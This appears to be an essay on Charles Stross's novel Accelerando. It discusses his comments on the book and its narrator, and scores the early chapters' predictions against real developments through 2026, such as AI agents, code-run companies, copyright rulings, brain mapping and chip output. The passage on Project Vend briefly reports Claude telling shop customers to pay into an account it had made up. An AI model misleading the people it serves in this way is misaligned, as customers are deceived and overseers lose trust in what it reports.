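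In his May 2026 comment on Hacker News, Stross added that nobody should ever call the book "techno-optimistic or pro-AI". By the end, he said, humanity is extinct and survives only as simulations or memories in something "arguably not alive". Another Hacker News user had independently come to a similar view. He had enjoyed the futurism as a young man, but saw the book as a tragedy when he reread it fifteen or twenty years later.

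### Is the cat telling the story?

Stross had already said part of this in the 2013 notes, where he called Aineko the book's narrative perspective and the cat's body "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster". But few readers seem to have worked it out for themselves. DD-B (2005), in *Book Note*, liked all the stories and wrote that "we never get any explanation of the cat".

The text supports a non-human narrator fairly well. The bulletin in chapter 2 addresses the reader as "human", and a later one uses "little tapeworm". The last chapter calls people an "anthropic infestation" and "canned apes". In the same chapter, Stross (2005) describes Aineko from the viewpoint of a small boy named Manni, as a "cat-thing" that "sounds resigned", and then reports what Manni's mother is doing light years away. Aineko could know all this if it were running both Manni and his mother, but the all-knowing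 narrator of any ordinary novel could know it too.

The claim that the survivors are simulations has weaker support. The setting allows it, since the Vile Offspring simulate the lives of dead people in chapter 8. But the last bulletin describes settlers who strip-mine planets, move moons and raise families, and whose grandparents would mostly recognise them. Aineko also bargains with Manfred, promising to leave the family alone for good if he accepts an offer. This would be odd if Aineko were simulating him, because Aineko could simply copy him or alter his mind. Stross could reply that Aineko made up the settlers, the moons and the bargain too. That would be consistent, but the same reply could explain away any passage, so the text can't confirm it.

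Stross's own accounts of the plot are also slightly unreliable. He told LessWrong that most of humanity is dead by chapter 8 and only refugees remain, but the bulletin in that chapter still gives a population of at least six billion, though Earth clearly doesn't have long left. In November 2003, before the last chapter had appeared in print, he told Lebkowsky's forum that his novel *Glasshouse* takes place several hundred years after *Accelerando*, which suggests he may not yet have decided on extinction.

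The dispute over the book's optimism remains whatever readers conclude about the cat. Even if the survivors are flesh and blood, they have lost Earth and nearly everything else in the solar system, and they live on the leftovers of minds that could destroy them.

### A religion and a bubble

In the same LessWrong thread, Stross attacked TESCREAL, the movement he thinks his readers belong to. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the historian Émile Torres coined the acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to AFP, their 2024 paper describes this bundle as one of the ideologies behind the race to build AI smarter than humans, and traces its roots to twentieth-century eugenics. Stross thinks the movement comes from bright people who grew up Christian, lost their faith and rebuilt Christianity's patterns out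 of technology. He adds that he was raised Jewish and wants no part of the movement.

Stross had been moving toward this view since 2011, when he called the subject "computational theology". He is now also writing fiction about it, including a story in which humanity's distant descendants fight holy wars over the rules of a heaven for uploaded minds that nobody has built.

The usual defence is that a resemblance to religion doesn't show whether a claim about machines is true. Commenters in a LessWrong thread on Stross's essay *Federov's Rapture* made this point about a paper by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord and others, which held that belief in the singularity rests on faith. One commenter wrote that if the critics think a singularity improbable, "they should just give arguments against" it. Arnold asked Stross, more gently, what a sensible attempt to model and prepare for the future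 would look like if it didn't feel like a religion. Stross replied that he was somewhat sceptical and moved on to the stock market.

The defenders have the stronger case on logic, because the soundness of Good's argument about machines that design better machines doesn't depend on its believers' religious background. But people who badly want to live forever have a motive to believe in uploading, and Stross's comparison is a fair reason to check those arguments with extra care.

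He did make a forecast about the market. He told Arnold that today's AI is "just a hype bubble" and that he was "pretty certain it's going to burst in the next few months". The comment appears in a copy of the page saved on October 4, 2025, so even on a generous reading, the period he gave ended around the middle of 2026.

The bubble had not burst by December 2026. A crash may still come, but too late to make the forecast right. Arnold agreed at the time that there was a bubble, but he didn't think it settled much, since the internet had taken over even after the dot-com crash.

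### Who has actually used it

Stross has complained that powerful people treat science fiction as a road map, which implies that it has changed what they build. Few people are documented as having been influenced by *Accelerando*, and most of them write about the future rather than build AI.

Arnold is the clearest case. An earlier LessWrong post, *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs*, used the novel as a model of how a fairly gradual takeoff might go. It judged the outcome "reasonably good, as things go", because the posthumans leave Earth alone, though in the novel they do so only until the 2080s. A commenter mentioned "the Accelerando scenario" without explaining it, so the book was evidently well known in that circle. Walker and McCluskey reviewed the novel, but neither credits it with changing their plans. *Concluding Unscientific Posthuman to the Singularitarian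 Fragments*, by the philosopher John Holbo (2009), is a comic essay in Manfred's honour that proposes rewriting Hegel as a P. G. Wodehouse novel.

Other claims of the book's influence rest on resemblance. AFP links its ideas to Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, but those ideas were circulating in Silicon Valley before Stross started writing it, and AFP doesn't report that either man has read him. A commenter on Arnold's post blamed fiction like *Accelerando* for some of the "near-messianic believers" of the 2000s, but didn't name any of them.

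OpenClaw, an AI agent program, has a lobster for a mascot. In eamag (2026), *Accelerando (2005)*, the Hacker News thread from that May, several readers wondered whether the lobster came from Stross. Another traced the name to a pun on Claude, Anthropic's model, which seems more likely. Nobody gave evidence that OpenClaw's makers had read the book.

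## The near-term chapters against the record to December 2026

The first three chapters are set in about 2012, 2015 and 2020, so all three dates have now passed. It is fairer to list the checkable claims in the text before looking up what happened, because the bulletins are so dense that a reader looking for hits will find plenty and probably overlook the misses.

In the table, "on time" means in real use within two years of the chapter's date. "Late or partial" means that it came later, or that only part of it exists by December 2026. The list leaves out jokes and anything too vague to check, such as a Middle East that is "just as bad as ever". The totals are rough because the list involves judgement and anyone compiling it in 2026 already knows the outcomes. The third column matters as much as the last, since Stross deserves less credit for things he could already have read about.

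| Chapter | Element | Around by 1999? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Lobsters" (2012) | Cheap online translation | Yes | On time |
| | Display glasses worn all day | Prototypes | Late or partial |
| | Software agents that do research and act for their owner | Prototypes | Late or partial |
| | AI that learns from downloaded media and risks a copyright suit | No | Late or partial |
| | Uploaded lobsters that can hold a conversation | No | Not happened |
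| | 250,000 ten-petaflop boards made every day | No | Not happened |
| | Microsoft broken up | Case in court | Not happened |
| | Communist government re-elected in Russia | Largest party in parliament | Not happened |
| | Satellite internet ruined by balloons and drones | No | Not happened |
| "Troubadour" (2015) | Robot warehouses for home delivery | Early versions | On time |
| | Model aircraft with cameras, adapted for war | Prototypes | On time |
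| | Cars that drive themselves | Prototypes | Late or partial |
| | Companies run by scripts, with no staff | No | Late or partial |
| | Lawsuits generated in bulk by machine | No | Late or partial |
| | Personal reputations traded on an exchange | Ratings only | Not happened |
| | President Santorum | He was a senator | Not happened |
| | NASA wound up | No | Not happened |
| | Economic growth above 20% a year | No | Not happened |
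| "Tourist" (2020) | A politician's staff working by video from several cities | Video calls | On time |
| | Ten microprocessors for every person | Partly | On time |
| | Machines replacing call-centre workers | Phone menus | Late or partial |
| | People who can't function without their devices | No | Late or partial |
| | Established experiments in emulating nervous tissue | Simple ones | Late or partial |
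| | A Chinese base on the Moon | No | Not happened |
| | A serious campaign for votes for AIs | No | Not happened |

Five predictions came true on time, nine came true late or only in part, and eleven haven't happened. All five on-time predictions describe things that existed in some form by 1999, so Stross's success was in predicting how far they would spread. One of the five was partly luck, since many political staff worked by video in 2020 because of a pandemic that isn't in the book.

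### Agents and glasses

When Manfred finds a dead kitten outside his hotel room in "Lobsters", he sends agents to look up arrest statistics and Dutch animal-cruelty law before deciding whether to call the police. By December 2026, this is an ordinary use of an AI agent. Agents also write and test software, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. According to *AI chips*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

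Stross had prototypes to work from. Rhodes and Starner's *Remembrance Agent* (1996) described a program that monitored what its user typed and displayed related notes and emails. Starner had been wearing a computer display over one eye at MIT since 1993.

The glasses have taken longer. Google sold its Glass headset to early testers in 2013 and stopped consumer sales less than two years later. Meta's Ray-Ban Display, which has a small screen in one lens and can caption or translate speech, went on sale in September 2025. In the meantime, people came to use smartphones for most of what Stross's characters do with glasses, although Manfred also carries a PDA.

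In *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, Arnold judged that most of chapter 1's technology "just barely exists today" and would probably exist properly within one to eight years. That estimate is about right for the agents and glasses but much too optimistic for the uploaded lobsters.

Manfred's collapse in "Tourist" is harder to score. Without his glasses he feels as though somebody has taken fifty points off his IQ. Researchers have measured much milder effects. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed Polish doctors who had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a growth 28.4% of the time before they started using it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. Shen and Tamkin's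 *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026) was a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those without one averaged 67%.

These studies are about skills that people lose or never acquire, whereas Manfred loses memories that he keeps in the glasses. The closest real event may be OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model in August 2025, when so many attached users protested that the company quickly brought it back for paying customers. A user of a commercial AI can therefore lose part of himself through a product update, as Manfred does through theft.

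### Companies without people

Manfred tells a lawyer that his companies' regulations "are written in Python". By the end of "Troubadour" he has 1,048,575 companies, which pass song rights among themselves, each holding a given song for about fifty milliseconds.

Something similar arrived almost on schedule. Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments, launched in July 2015, four months before the chapter's date. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into The DAO, a venture fund on Ethereum with no directors or staff, whose rules were its code. Within weeks an attacker used a flaw in the code to drain about a third of the money. With so much at stake, most of Ethereum's users agreed to override the company's rules and rewrite the ledger to take the money back.

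Company law has mostly moved away from Manfred's scheme. When Stross was writing, an English company could have another company as its only director. Since 2008 British law has required at least one human director, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be human. But in 2021 Wyoming let an algorithm manage a limited liability company, provided that somebody can update the code.

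Even where the law allows it, the software has to be able to run a business. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company's model Claude ran a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. It found suppliers and set prices, but it sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and lost money. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3%. That is a large gain in a year, but a firm that failed more than half its commissions wouldn't last long without people to catch the failures.

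Call centres show the same unevenness. Jack, the teenager who steals Manfred's glasses, has a mother who lost her call-centre job because "Humans aren't needed on the end of a phone anymore". The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, but a year later the company was hiring people for customer service again.

The best real parallel to the lawsuits that hit Manfred every sixteen seconds is mass arbitration. Companies wrote contracts that forced customers into private arbitration, and law firms responded by filing thousands of nearly identical claims at once, each of which cost the company a fee. The games company Valve dropped its arbitration clause in 2024 after such a campaign. The tactic works much as in the novel, but lawyers run it and human judges can punish its abuse.

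### Lobsters and copyright

The lobsters tell Manfred that learning English was easy. They created a "billion-node neural network" and fed it *Teletubbies* and *Sesame Street* at top speed. They speak badly on purpose because they fear the programmes contain hidden fingerprints that would let the owners trace the copying.

This may be the best guess in the three chapters. Nobody in 1999 was suing over the training of neural networks, but by the mid-2020s authors, newspapers, record labels and film studios were. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company settled that September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. By the judge's reasoning, the lobsters' legal problem would be downloading the material rather than learning from it.

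Other courts have disagreed about whether a model itself contains copies. In November 2025 a London court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion doesn't store copies of its training pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. Stross was wrong about who would be sued. His lobsters expect to be sued themselves, but real claimants sue the company because it has the money.

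### Why a wiring map isn't a lobster

Stross's lobsters also have a real precedent. At the University of California, San Diego, Szücs and colleagues carried out one step of the Moravec procedure, for one cell, by connecting an electronic neuron they had built to living cells from a lobster's stomach ganglion. In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), they reported that the electronic neuron could restore the circuit's normal rhythm when it was impaired.

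Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986. A complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections, followed in 2024, and in 2025 a consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing some 200,000 cells. Franklin calls the uploaded lobsters a "ten-million-neuron network", but the usual estimate for a real lobster is about 100,000 neurons, fewer than the fly has, so size is no longer the main obstacle to uploading one.

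A map shows which cells connect, but reveals much less about what the connections do. The classic demonstration is the lobster's own stomach circuit. Prinz, Bucher and Marder, in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of it. All had the same wiring, but most didn't produce the animal's normal rhythm. Among those that did, the strengths of the connections varied widely. Chemicals in the animal's blood can also switch the circuit from one rhythm to another without changing the wiring. An emulation would need all of these settings and the rules by which they change as the animal learns.

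Simple models can still do surprisingly well. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the mapped fly brain with every neuron treated as the same simple unit, and correctly predicted many of the cells involved in feeding and grooming. The model is useful for studying flies in general, but it doesn't preserve what one particular fly had learned, and preserving that is the point of uploading.

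### An employment contract for software

Manfred gets the lobsters their contract by patenting the use of lobster-derived autopilots in spacecraft. He does this on the morning of the negotiation and assigns the rights to his foundation, so Franklin can't use lobsters at all unless he employs them. The scheme leaves open whether a court would recognise a lobster as an employee.

An American or British court in 2026 would not recognise an employment contract with an AI system, because both parties must be legal persons and no AI system is one. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in March 2025 that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work. Idaho and Utah have banned legal personhood for AI. Utah's 2024 law also denies it to non-human animals, so both exclusions would apply to the novel's uploaded lobsters.

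Ordinary lobsters have gained more legal recognition than AI has. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises them as sentient, while Franklin doubted that the uploaded lobsters were. AI has received only voluntary gestures. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end abusive conversations, and promised to preserve the weights of retired models for as long as the company exists. No parliament is considering anything like Gianni's amendment. Manfred may still turn out to be right that the first decision about software minds will shape all the later ones, but legislators have so far set the opposite precedent to the one he wanted.

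### Boards, babies and watts

Stross's 250,000 boards a day can be roughly compared with real output. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures capacity in "H100-equivalents", calculated by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The H100's peak rate is about 2 × 10^15 such operations per second, based on the rating in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*. One of Stross's ten-petaflop boards therefore equals five H100s, and a day's production equals 1.25 million.

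Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. The total was therefore about 20 million around the end of 2025. The stock had tripled that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and the capacity sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Extrapolating these figures to December 2026 gives about 50 million installed and some 140,000 more each day. That daily addition is a ninth of what factories make each day in Stross's 2012. At the present growth rate, production would reach his figure in about 2029, 17 years later than in the novel.

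Even this comparison makes the real chips look too fast, because when Stross was writing, a petaflop normally meant 64-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 is about thirty times slower.

The same figures give a date for the novel's Singularity threshold of 1 MIPS per gram of planet, if one 8-bit operation counts as one instruction:

- Threshold: 2 × 10^36 instructions per second
- Installed in December 2026: 5 × 10^7 chips × 2 × 10^15 = 10^23 per second
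- Shortfall: a factor of 2 × 10^13, or about 44 doublings
- Time at nine months per doubling: 33 years, so about 2060

Leaving out phones and ordinary computers hardly affects the 2060 date, since doubling the starting figure would bring it forward by only nine months. But the date assumes that the trend continues, and physics and money are both obstacles to that.

The first obstacle is power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 kilowatts each, including cooling and other overheads. The threshold requires 10^21 H100-equivalents, which would draw about 10^24 watts at that rate. That is 0.3% of the Sun's output and about six million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If the chips were all on Earth, its surface would have to reach about 14,000 degrees, more than twice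 the temperature of the Sun's surface, to radiate the heat away.

Chips will certainly become more efficient. But even if they reached the theoretical minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature, and each instruction erased only one bit, the threshold would still take about 6 × 10^15 watts, some 300 times humanity's current energy use. So the novel is right that a civilisation heading for this threshold would need to move its computers into space.

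Money would probably run out sooner. Epoch AI (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year. For capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year, spending has to rise by about 68% a year, or a thousandfold in a little over thirteen years. Only an economy growing as fast as the one Gianni expects could pay for that.

### Presidents and Moon bases

Most of the clear misses are in politics and space. The US president in November 2015 was Barack Obama, not Rick Santorum, who had sought the Republican nomination in 2012 and lost. Russia's Communists were the largest party in parliament when Stross began writing, so their return to power was a reasonable extrapolation, but they came a distant second to Vladimir Putin's party in the December 2011 election. Stross did better on the character of the regime, which Manfred describes as apparatchiks and "Putinesque puritanism".

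In "Troubadour", NASA has been shut down by 2015. In reality, one of its spacecraft flew past Pluto that year, and in April 2026 the agency sent four astronauts around the Moon. China has landed several robots there, but the story's Moonbase Mao doesn't exist. Stross also had satellite internet losing to balloons and solar-powered drones. Google's parent company gave up on its balloons in 2021, Facebook had already dropped its drone, and SpaceX's Starlink had more than nine million customers by the end of 2025. Stross underestimated both NASA and satellite internet because he assumed that the space industry would stay depressed until lobsters revived it.

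### What is missing

The novel has no large language models, or at least none that Stross treats as important. Before making a phone call, the uploaded lobsters use a big neural network to pick up English from downloaded media, which is fairly close to the method that produced the AI of the 2020s. The serious routes to machine intelligence in these chapters are copying brains and adding agents to a person's mind. Franklin dismisses the lobsters as a network "hooked up to a syntax engine and a crappy knowledge base". In the 2020s, language came first, and the models grew far more capable without anybody copying an animal's brain.

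Stross also missed who would own the machines. In the novel, computing power is cheap and widely owned, and by 2020 hobbyists print new chip designs at home on inkjet printers. The thousand petaflops behind Manfred's glasses would take about 500 H100s, drawing over half a megawatt, and almost no individual owns that many. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026).

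One of the five owners is Microsoft, which Stross imagined broken up. A judge ordered the company split in two in June 2000, but an appeals court threw out the order in June 2001, the cover date of the *Asimov's* issue that carried "Lobsters".
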